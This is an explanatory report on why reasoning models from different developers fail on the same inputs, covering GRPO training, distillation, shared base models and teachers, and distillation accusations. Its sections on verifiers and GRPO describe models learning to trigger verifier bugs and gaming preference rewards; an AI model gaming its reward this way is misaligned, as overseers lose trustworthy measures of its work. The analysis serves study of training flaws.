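# Correlated failure from shared reinforcement learning recipes, base models and distillation

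## How reasoning models are trained and how their failures become correlated

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working (a reasoning trace) before answering. Correlated failure means that two or more models fail on the same inputs more often than their separate error rates would predict. Many reasoning models from different developers are built from the same few parts, so they may also have the same faults. Using one model to check another, or taking a vote among several, is of little use if the models fail on the same inputs.

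### From base model to reasoning model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts a network's initially random weights so that it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of existing text. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about the world, but it only continues text, so it may well follow an exam question with another exam question. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that every token counts equally in pretraining, whatever its quality. A base model therefore has no way to tell a preferred answer from a poor one.

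Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The model still learns to predict the next token, but now from a curated set of questions with good answers. For a reasoning model, those answers include the step-by-step reasoning, which is sometimes thousands of words long and often written by another model.

Reasoning models get most of their distinctive behavior from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a training stage in which nobody supplies worked solutions. The model samples several answers to a question, a verifier determines which of them earn a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make rewarded answers more probable and the others less probable. The verifier can be a program that compares the final answer with a key, a test suite that runs the model's code, or a second language model that acts as judge. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the best-known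 RLVR algorithm, scores each answer against the other answers to the same question. If the model writes sixteen answers and the verifier accepts four, GRPO raises the probability of those four and lowers that of the other twelve. If the verifier accepts all sixteen or none, every answer gets the same score and the model learns nothing from the question.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The model is old by now, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still ranks its recipe as the clearest documented one. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes two models, R1-Zero and R1. For R1-Zero, the company skipped fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model, with 32 questions per training step and 16 sampled answers to each. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to putting the working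 between the right tags. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the model's written reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, so for R1 the company began with thousands of readable worked examples, ran reinforcement learning, filtered the model's own output for another round of fine-tuning, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. The last round added learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, but only in the final 400 of its 1,700 steps, because training on the preference rewards for longer could lead the model to game them.

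Apart from the tags, R1-Zero's reward depended only on whether a verifier accepted the final answer, not on how the model reached it. Verifiers make mistakes. A checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2" (a false negative), and a test suite that covers too few cases may pass a broken program (a false positive). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier error, notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

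### Distillation, the cheaper route

A developer with less money can skip most of this and train a model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. DeepSeek itself fine-tuned several smaller models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families on R1's output, using about 800,000 samples for the Qwen students. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the company reported that these distilled models did better than the small models it had tried to train directly with reinforcement learning.

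Distillation can use soft labels or hard labels. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra a probability of 90% and Sydney 8%. Soft-label distillation trains the student to reproduce those probabilities. In hard-label distillation, the teacher writes a word, usually Canberra but occasionally Sydney, and the student learns to predict that word. Soft labels contain more information, but they require the teacher's probabilities, which a closed model's interface may not provide. Standard soft-label distillation also requires the teacher and student to share a token vocabulary. Hard labels need only text, so anyone can train any model on R1's traces once they are public.

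Hard labels do not, in principle, filter out the teacher's less likely mistakes. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Kacuila and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard result that the hard-label loss, averaged over many samples, has the same optimum as the usual soft-label loss. The student therefore learns to give the Sydney answers about as often as the teacher did, unless somebody removes them from the file first. With limited data and a small student, the two losses can still lead to different results.

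Newer recipes mix the stages more freely. In on-policy distillation, which Song and Zheng (2026) review in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, the student writes its own answer and the teacher guides it along the way, so the student gets help where it goes wrong. Some developers now train their own teachers. *Motif 3* (2026) describes training six specialists with GRPO and a seventh, for software engineering, by fine-tuning, then distilling all seven into a single model. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach with twelve specialists. In such a pipeline, a verifier's mistake can pass into a specialist and then from the specialist into the finished model.

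A developer can take the base model, the algorithm, the verifier or the teacher from somebody else, and these differ in how much information they carry. A base model supplies weights that contain everything learned in pretraining, and a teacher can supply text or probabilities on any subject. A verifier supplies only scores, though a great many of them. An algorithm contains no knowledge of the world, only a rule for turning scores into weight updates. Sharing one is very unlikely to make two models give the same wrong date, but it might well push both towards the same habits.

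### What counts as correlated failure

Let p₁ and p₂ be the error rates of two models, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors: 0 if they err independently, and 1 if they fail on exactly the same questions. The share of questions on which both are wrong is then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this identity for pairs of models that accept the same false claim, but it holds for any two events. If two models are each wrong on 10% of questions and err independently, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. With an error correlation of 0.4, both are wrong on 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 4.6%, out of a possible maximum of 10%. If the second model is used to check the first, it would miss 10% of the first model's mistakes when errors are independent and 46% when the correlation is 0.4.

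A higher correlation does not always mean more joint failures, because joint failures also depend on each model's error rate. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of questions, with an error correlation of 0.1. Both are wrong on 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.16 = 5.6% of questions. If their developers then adopt the same excellent teacher, and the error rates fall to 10% while the correlation rises to 0.4, joint failures drop to 4.6%. However, the second model is now less likely to catch a mistake the first makes. A lower correlation, in turn, does not always mean far fewer joint failures. When Gorbett and colleagues read verdicts from the internal activations of 15 open models, pairs from different families had a lower error correlation than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but they accepted the same false claim almost as often (8.9% against 9.8%).

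Two models can be wrong on the same question without giving the same wrong answer. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) drew this distinction in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report on safety-critical software in which separate teams write versions of a program and a majority vote settles each output. If two of three versions fail with different outputs, there is no majority and the failure can be noticed, but if they fail with the same output, they outvote the correct version. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, multiply two rates: how often both models are wrong when at least one is, and how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In the 10% example, at least one model errs on 15.4% of questions and both err on 4.6%, so the first rate is about 30%. On a four-option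 test, models that chose among the three wrong options at random would agree on a third of the questions they both got wrong, and the product would be 10%. If they always chose the same wrong option, it would be 30%. Some studies report only one of the two rates. For example, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measure agreement only where both models are wrong, so their figures do not translate directly into rates of joint failure.

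### Common cause, convergence and difficulty

Two models that fail together may have inherited the flaw from a part they share. Engineers call this a common cause, as when two pumps stop because they share a power supply. The models may also have acquired the flaw separately, from different parts, which is convergence. For example, two developers might write their own verifiers that both reward answers that sound confident. The distinction matters because replacing the shared part fixes a flaw with a common cause but not one that arose by convergence.

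Real cases are hard to sort into these two categories. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known outcomes and found that the models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, although different companies built them. It offers three possible explanations: the models learned from much the same public internet, training on human feedback pulled them towards similar habits, and all three are transformers. The overlap in text is a common cause, though it acts earlier than any of the four parts above. The effect of human feedback looks more like convergence.

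Then there is the dullest explanation, which is that some questions are hard. It needs no shared parts and no shared flaw, and it can produce as much correlation as one likes. Suppose that on 22% of questions every model has a 46% chance of failing, and that on the rest no model ever fails. Suppose further that on any given question the models fail independently of one another. Each model is then wrong on about 10% of questions, and any two are both wrong on about 4.7%, almost the same as in the example with a correlation of 0.4. The general rule goes back to Eckhardt and Lee, and Popov and Littlewood (2004) restate it in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*. For two versions drawn independently from the same population,

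P(both fail) = P(one fails)² + variance of difficulty,

where the difficulty of an input is the proportion of the population that fails on it. Unless every input is equally difficult, versions that nobody coordinated will still fail together more often than independence predicts.

Difficulty in this sense depends on the population of models as much as on the question. If every developer starts from one base model, and that model has the wrong date for a battle, then a question about that date counts as difficult. The formula does not separate an inherited flaw like this from a hard question. Popov and Littlewood also treat versions that come from two different methods of development, where a covariance between difficulty under one method and difficulty under the other replaces the variance. The covariance is smaller, and may be negative, when the two methods lead to failures on different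 inputs. Showing that a shared component matters therefore requires comparing pairs of models that share it with pairs that do not, on the same questions and at similar accuracy.

A recent experiment shows how hard it can be to separate the causes of correlated failure. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program separately, and the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed an entrance test of 200 cases and were then run on a million random inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 115 inputs, but this happened on 429. Most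 of the faulty programs had trouble with the same two conditions in the specification, which called for the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which is different whenever the triangle is obtuse. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

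The models may all have learned the shortcut from the same public code, or each may have found it independently because it is the obvious thing to try. The human programmers of 1986 also made most of their mistakes in geometry, although they shared no training beyond a university curriculum, which suggests that the task itself led to the errors. Majority voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131 across all possible groups of three programs.

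Errors in the answer key can also look like correlated failure, because every model that gives the true answer to a mislabelled question is marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, audited its questions for such errors and flagged 5.5% as possibly mislabelled. Leaving these out changed the models' average error by only about 5%, so the answer key was not the main source of the shared error here. The study could not determine whether the models erred alike because of similar training text or because of the questions themselves.

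### What has to hold for a shared part to be the cause

For a shared part to cause correlated failure, three things must be true:

1. Several developers use the part.
2. The part carries the flaw, in the sense that a model trained with it acquires the flaw.
3. The flaw survives whatever each developer does afterwards.

If any one of these is false, the part is not to blame, however suspicious it looks. Different kinds of evidence bear on each.

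Technical reports and model cards show which base models, algorithms and teachers developers share, some of them in detail. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the fine-tuning set for the reasoning version of Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, held about 2.3 million traces from just two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Few models can be examined this closely. The makers of Olmo 3 published their data along with the weights, and *Olmo 3* (2025) presents the model as the only reasoning model whose traces can be followed back to the original training data. Even a complete record establishes only which parts developers used, and two models with R1 as a teacher may or may not make the same mistakes.

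Evidence that a part carries a flaw comes from the mathematics of the algorithm, from audits of verifiers, and from experiments in which researchers plant a trait in a teacher and look for it in the student. An audit alone is not enough, because a verifier can be wrong on a known share of answers without any model learning anything bad from it. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, random marking errors mostly slowed learning, whereas false positives that a model could learn to trigger sometimes wrecked it. Researchers have to train a model against a verifier to find out which kind of error it makes. Experiments that apply the same training to different base models show whether an effect comes from the training or was already present in the base model.

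Checkpoints from one model's training can help show whether a flaw from a shared component survives later training. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared checkpoints of Olmo 3 to study how models choose between gambles. The conversational version of Olmo 3 began as a copy of the reasoning version after its first fine-tuning, and its developers then fine-tuned it again on other data. The two versions made different choices. The later stages, preference tuning and RLVR, had no systematic effect on either. This evidence is limited because it covers one model family and concerns preferences rather than errors. If flaws behave the same way, one introduced by fine-tuning data could survive later reinforcement learning unchanged, but fine-tuning again on different data might well remove it.

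Reported faults in finished models, and measurements of how often released models fail together, come at the end of this chain. They are the only evidence about the products people use. But a high rate of joint failure could arise because all three conditions held, or because of convergence or a batch of hard questions. A low rate suggests that some step in the chain failed, but doesn't show which one.

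## How many developers share the same base models, algorithms, verifiers and teachers

A component can cause correlated failure only if several developers use it. The public record for base models is good because most open models are on Hugging Face, a website that hosts the weights, counts downloads and lets uploaders name the model a new one is derived from. The record for teachers is less complete. Developers disclose their algorithms and verifiers only in technical reports, if at all.

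### Base models

The longest series of counts comes from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which combined Hugging Face's entire download history with information about each model's parents, architecture and training. It covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models, each downloaded at least 200 times, between June 2020 and August 2025. Automated software keeps downloading some old models for years without using them, so the main figures include only downloads within a year of a model's creation. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, DeepSeek's accounted for 9.6% of downloads and Alibaba's Qwen family for 4.6%. The most downloaded model was DeepSeek-R1, with 2.8%.

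These shares look modest partly because the study also counts image, speech and video models. They also look modest because the top-ranked developer, the LM Studio community with 16.4%, repackages other people's models to run in a desktop program. Qwen models downloaded from there count toward LM Studio's share, so 4.6% understates how widely people use Qwen.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers only language models, about 1,500 of them. Qwen overtook Meta's Llama family in September 2025, and by March 2026 it had 942.1 million downloads against Llama's 476.0 million. Derivatives, the fine-tuned or otherwise adapted models that other people build on a base, matter more for correlated failure than downloads. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11%.

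Newer figures show the same pattern. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report from August 2026 that counts 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 4.7 times as many as Llama has, with 180 to 210 new ones arriving each day. Google's models had 82,506. Alibaba gave Fortune (2026) much higher figures for Qwen, with more than 300,000 derivatives and over 3 billion downloads in six months, whereas Hugging Face put Google at 418 million downloads and Meta at 227 million for 2026 so far. Alibaba has an interest in the larger count, but counting rules alone can make a large difference. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025), in *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads*, found more than 750 million downloads in 2025 for the small Qwen2.5 models alone. Lambert and Brand, who filter out suspicious spikes in the older data, had counted 325.4 million for the whole Qwen family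 by September of that year. The absolute numbers deserve little weight, though Qwen comes out ahead of Llama in both counts.

Ranking open models by how much text people generate with them gives a different leader. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, DeepSeek had 31.1% of open-model traffic in January 2026 and the phone maker Xiaomi had 27.2%, according to Lambert and Brand. Qwen leads in downloads because of its small models. Six versions of Qwen3, each with at most 8 billion parameters, had about as many downloads in February 2026 as all the models from six rival companies combined. Researchers and hobbyists can afford to fine-tune models of that size. The figures for Qwen are therefore a good guide to which models people build on, but not to which ones they use most.

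At a 69% share, the chance that two new derivatives picked at random both have a parent from the Qwen family is 0.69², or about 48%. That share is from February 2026, which may not be typical because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month. Lambert and Brand describe a steadier share of 40% or more since May 2025, and at exactly 40% the chance is 16%.

Models in the same family do not always share a base model. Alibaba has published more than 460 Qwen models, and a developer who builds on Qwen2.5 starts with different weights from one who builds on Qwen3. Two models can also be too closely related to count as separate cases. A compressed copy of a model will fail on most of the same questions as the original simply because it is a copy. Lambert and Brand exclude the most common kinds of repackaged copies for this reason.

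Most of the American open models with over 100 billion parameters released between January and July 2026 build on Chinese models, according to a summary of Hugging Face's August report by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (*过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*). But many of these are compressed versions, format conversions or adaptations to particular chips, which the chip makers Nvidia and AMD publish in large numbers. Cogito v2.1 is a clearer case of one company building its product on another's base model. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) describes it as a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-V3 and as the leading American open model at its release in November 2025.

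These counts measure exposure to a possible flaw and do not show that any derivative acquired one. They also miss derivatives whose developers did not name the parent, and products that companies run on their own servers without publishing the weights. The training data of base models is also getting harder to trace. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that 79.3% of downloads in 2022 went to models whose developers disclosed available training data, and that this share had fallen to 39% by 2025. Two base models with different names may have learned from much of the same text, and outsiders cannot check this for most base models.

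### DeepSeek-R1 as a teacher

Hugging Face records models' parents but not their teachers, so there is no count of models trained on R1's output comparable to the count of Qwen's derivatives. Several other signs indicate how widely that output spread.

DeepSeek released six R1-distilled models along with R1 in January 2025, four on Qwen2.5 bases and two on Llama bases. The licence allows anyone to modify and redistribute the models, and to train other models on their output. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that within about a week developers had made more than 500 derivatives of R1, which together had 2.5 million downloads, about five times as many as the official weights.

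The distilled models were also downloaded far more than their teacher, R1, which is too large for most people to run. A later listing of the *DeepSeek-R1* collection on Hugging Face shows 7.9 million downloads for the six distilled models and 1.2 million for R1. The four with Qwen bases accounted for 83% of the 7.9 million. In May 2025 DeepSeek distilled an updated R1 into a Qwen3 base, and the same listing shows another half a million downloads for that model.

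Someone who fine-tunes a Qwen model distilled from R1 inherits both the Qwen weights and whatever the model learned from R1. If two such models fail together, either could be the cause. Comparing them with the Llama models distilled from R1 can help separate the two causes, because those models have the same teacher but a different base.

Developers who wanted to use their own base model could train on R1's traces directly. In May 2025 Hugging Face's Open-R1 project, an open attempt to reproduce R1, published Mixture-of-Thoughts, a dataset of 350,000 R1 traces in mathematics, programming and science. Roughly half of them, the science traces, came from a dataset that Nvidia had released with its Llama-Nemotron models. So two developers may choose different datasets and still train on some of the same traces.

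Guha and colleagues (2025) compared several teachers in *OpenThoughts* and found that students learned more from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, than from R1, although R1 scored higher on most benchmarks. The first OpenThoughts collection contained 114,000 traces from R1, while the third contained 1.2 million from QwQ. Models trained on the third collection therefore still share a teacher, but it is QwQ instead of R1.

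### What nine published recipes have in common

Information about algorithms and verifiers has to come from the developers' own technical reports. The table compares nine reasoning models from 2025, as described in *DeepSeek-R1*, *Kimi k1.5*, *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, *Llama-Nemotron*, *Qwen3 Technical Report*, *Magistral*, *MiniMax-M1*, *GLM-4.5* and *Olmo 3*. "Undisclosed" means the developer fine-tuned the model on reasoning traces without naming the model that wrote them.

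| Model | Base model | RL algorithm | Verifier | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base (own) | GRPO | Answer matching and code tests; reward models for helpfulness and safety | Earlier DeepSeek models |
| Kimi k1.5 (Moonshot AI) | Own | A form of mirror descent | Answer checks, code tests, a reward model for mathematics | Undisclosed |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (Microsoft) | Phi-4 (own) | GRPO | Answer matching in mathematics | OpenAI's o3-mini |
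| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, pruned | GRPO | Llama 3.3 70B, comparing the answer with a key | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba), largest models | Own | GRPO | Rules; a Qwen2.5 model as judge for general tasks | QwQ-32B (own) |
| Magistral Medium (Mistral AI) | Mistral Medium 3 (own) | GRPO, modified | Answer matching and code tests | None |
| MiniMax-M1 | MiniMax-Text-01 (own) | CISPO | Rules, code tests, a generative reward model | Undisclosed |
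| GLM-4.5 (Z.AI) | Own | GRPO, modified | Answer checks, code tests, reward models | Own specialist models; source of their first traces undisclosed |
| Olmo 3 Think (Allen Institute for AI) | Olmo 3 Base (own) | GRPO, modified | Answer matching, code tests, instruction checks, a model as judge | QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 |

Seven of the nine developers used GRPO or a modified version of it. The other two used CISPO and Kimi's mirror descent, which have different formulas for turning scores into weight updates but still score each answer against the average for other answers to the same question. Developers were still using this group comparison in 2026, for example in the six GRPO-trained specialists behind Motif 3. If the comparison pushes models towards some bad habit, nearly every open reasoning model with a published recipe has been exposed to it.

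Of the larger developers discussed here, only Nvidia started from another company's base model, and it later trained its own for the Nemotron 3 series. The heavy concentration on Qwen in the Hugging Face figures comes mostly from smaller developers and researchers. If Kimi and GLM fail on the same questions, a shared base model is not a plausible reason.

Verifiers are the hardest to compare. Almost every developer in the table checks mathematical answers against a key and runs code against tests, but the programs that do this may have quite different bugs. Companies that installed the same open-source checker share every mistake in it, while those that each wrote their own share very little. Small developers probably share checkers more often, because a checker tends to come with the software they use for training. Open-R1, for example, uses Hugging Face's Math-Verify. The reports are sometimes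 more specific when the verifier is a language model. The judges for Llama-Nemotron and Qwen3 are both open models, so other developers could use them too.

The table also shows some overlap in teachers. Llama-Nemotron and Olmo 3 both learned from R1, and Qwen3 and Olmo 3 both learned from QwQ-32B. Mistral trained Magistral Medium without traces from any existing reasoning model, then used it to teach the smaller Magistral Small. This makes Magistral Medium a useful comparison when a flaw is suspected to come from a shared teacher. Three developers in the table did not say where their first traces came from. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish no comparable recipes for their leading models.

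### Accusations of undisclosed distillation

Some of the undisclosed teachers may be American. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training on output from its Claude models without permission. According to its post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses, request details and signs of the infrastructure used, and in some cases other firms had seen the same activity. The post does not include the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

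The DeepSeek requests are the smallest group but perhaps the most relevant. Some asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would make it a teacher. Others asked it to grade answers against a rubric, which would make it a verifier. If Anthropic's account is right, models from different companies could share a verifier that none of their technical reports mentions. It is hard to judge how much difference 150,000 exchanges would make. That is less than a fifth of the 800,000 samples on which DeepSeek fine-tuned its Qwen students, but R1's own training started from only a few thousand readable examples.

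Anthropic made a larger claim in June, about Alibaba. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from an American think tank, gives the figure as 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. The think tank is sympathetic to the accusation but labels all these numbers as allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified.

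On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026) on distillation by Chinese companies, with more detail than US officials had given in similar accusations before. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleges that they took billions of tokens from American models, that the Chinese government probably knew, and that distillation is the core of how these companies develop their models. It also lists the models that each company used. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, gives the entry for Z.AI as billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. If the lists are right, all six companies have Claude as a teacher and five also have an OpenAI model, which would be considerably more overlap than the published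 recipes show.

But the lists contain at least one inconsistency. The advisory says DeepSeek distilled a dozen models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and it includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among them. Those two models came out in August and September 2025, after the period the advisory gives and too late to have helped train the original R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or they may have combined several campaigns into one account. Either way, the lists are not reliable enough to establish which teacher influenced which model.

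China's foreign ministry called on the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), which also reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions. The commerce ministry called the claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if the US acted on them, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), in the state newspaper *Global Times*. It also defended distillation as a common way for models to learn from one another, and it had said in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models. The ministry meant this as a charge of hypocrisy, but if the claim is true, Chinese models also serve as teachers for American ones.

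Moonshot employee Randy Xian gave a more specific answer when the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, first accused the company in July of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes Xian pointing out that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, which would leave 15 days to train a frontier model. This is a fair argument against K3 being a copy of Fable 5, but it does not rule out a late round of fine-tuning on Fable 5's answers, which could fit into two weeks. Anthropic says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Other experts whom Shen quotes objected that US officials had given no justification for the claim, and that a model's output is not under copyright. Copyright may matter in court, but it has no bearing on whether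 the models share a teacher.

Chinese models may also have learned from American ones through text on the web. DeepSeek acknowledges in its R1 paper that some of the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not add such text on purpose. Anyone who trains on recent web pages is likely to have the same problem, so a company can truthfully deny distilling a model and still have learned from it.

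Almost everyone who has spoken about the accusations has something to gain. Anthropic sells models that compete with the Chinese ones, and it argues in its post that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, cited distillation as the reason China could never get ahead in AI. The Chinese companies and their government want credit for their engineering and want to avoid sanctions. These interests don't make the accusations false, and Anthropic can see its own traffic, so it is reasonable to believe that large-scale distillation took place but remain unsure of the quantities. Even an exact number of exchanges would not show how many were used in training or what the students learned.

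The advisory's recommendations could make the problem worse. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" to users they suspect of distillation, to make the copied output less valuable. If a provider makes the same alterations for every suspect, several companies may train on the same deliberate errors, and neither the provider nor the companies would have much reason to disclose it.

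## What the mathematics of GRPO predicts for models trained with it

Most of the published recipes use some version of GRPO, and its formula is simple enough to check by hand for undesirable tendencies it might give every model trained with it. These tendencies depend on which version a developer uses.

### From scores to weight updates

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights to raise its expected reward. This is the reward for each possible answer, multiplied by the probability that the model gives that answer, and summed over all answers. Nobody can compute the sum, because there are far too many possible answers. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, go through the standard way round this problem, which turns the slope of the expected reward into an average over answers that the model samples:

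slope of expected reward = average of (reward × slope of the answer's log-probability).

The slope of an answer's log-probability is the direction to move the weights to make that answer more probable. The developer samples some answers and moves the weights in each answer's direction, in proportion to its reward.

Subtracting the same number from every reward does not change this average. The probabilities of all answers must add up to one, so equal pushes on all of them cancel out. But subtracting the typical reward makes the estimate much less noisy. An answer's reward minus the typical reward is its advantage, which is positive if the answer did better than usual and negative if it did worse. PPO, GRPO's predecessor, trains a second network to predict the typical reward. GRPO instead uses the average reward for a group of answers to the same question, which saves the memory that network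 would need.

The advantage of answer i in GRPO is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where rᵢ is the verifier's reward for the answer, usually 1 or 0, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question and two are correct. Then μ = 2/8 = 0.25 and σ = √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. In general, if k of G answers are correct, the two advantages are √((G − k)/k) and −√(k/(G − k)), as Huang, Zeng and colleagues note in *Balanced Aggregation* (2026).

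| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so a rare success gets a large positive advantage and each of the many failures gets a small negative one.

The quantity that GRPO tries to raise is the average, over all questions, of

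J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ min( wᵢₜAᵢ , clip(wᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ),

and the loss that the software minimizes is −J. Here Tᵢ is the number of tokens in answer i, and t counts through them. The ratio wᵢₜ is the probability that the model now gives to token t, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the answer. The ratio starts at 1 and drifts, because developers usually make several updates from one batch of answers. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest limit, and ε is often 0.2. Taking the smaller of the two products means that a token in an accepted answer gets no further push once it is 20% more probable than when the model wrote it. A token in a rejected answer gets no further push once it is 20% less probable. DeepSeek's original formula also subtracts a penalty for straying too far from a reference copy of the model, which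 many later versions leave out.

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a model makes an error in a calculation and a second error cancels it, the verifier accepts the final answer and GRPO makes both errors more likely.

### Why GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts

The reward is the only information in the GRPO formula that comes from outside the model, so an answer that passes the verifier by luck or through a bug counts exactly as much as a correct one.

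Suppose a question is so hard that all eight answers are wrong, but one triggers a bug in the verifier and earns the reward. Its advantage is +2.65, the same as for a lone correct answer. If the trick works reliably, more of the later answers will use it. When four of the eight use it, the other four get −1 each, and when seven use it, the remaining one gets −2.65. Once all eight use it, every advantage is zero and training on that question stops with the trick in place. Random marking errors do not build up like this, because the accepted answers have nothing in common for the updates to reinforce.

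However, the model has to try the trick first. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the general point that a reward can be given only for behaviour that a model tries. If a model uses the trick in 5% of its answers, a group of 16 answers has a 56% chance of containing it at least once. If the model uses it in 0.1% of answers, the chance is 1.6%. Over 10,000 questions on which the trick would work, though, even the lower rate would produce it in about 160 groups. Two developers with the same faulty verifier might therefore get the same exploit in both models, or in only one, depending on their base models and how long they train.

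### Biases from length, difficulty and clipping

Dividing by Tᵢ spreads each answer's advantage over its tokens. If two wrong answers from the group with two correct ones are 1,000 and 4,000 tokens long, both have an advantage of −0.58, but this is −0.00058 per token for the short answer and −0.00014 for the long one. Training therefore discourages each token of a wrong answer less when the answer is longer. Among correct answers, it favors shorter ones, which get a larger reward per token.

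Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that high accuracy leads a model to give shorter answers and low accuracy leads it to give longer ones. They expect the effect to be modest in GRPO because correct and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update. If the effect does matter, models trained with GRPO by different developers should all tend to ramble on questions they cannot answer.

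Dividing by σ makes very easy and very hard questions count for more relative to middling ones, though still for less than them. Without the division, the advantages in a group of eight answers with one correct would be +0.875 and −0.125, and in a group with four correct they would be +0.5 and −0.5. Their sizes add up to 1.75 for the first group and 4 for the second, so the hard question would count 44% as much as the middling one. With the division, the totals are 5.29 and 8, so it counts 66% as much. A question with seven correct answers has the same weight as a question with one.

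This can also magnify a verifier's mistakes. The single accepted answer to a hard question has the largest positive advantage in the table but may be a false positive, and the single rejected answer to an easy question has the largest negative advantage but may be a false negative. How often this happens depends on the verifier's error rates.

Clipping applies to the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so a common token can gain much more probability than a rare one. With ε at 0.2, a token that had a 2% probability when the model generated it can rise to 2.4% before clipping stops pushing it up, and a token at 60% can rise to 72%. Clipping doesn't limit increases for a token at 90%, because 1.2 × 90% is 108%.

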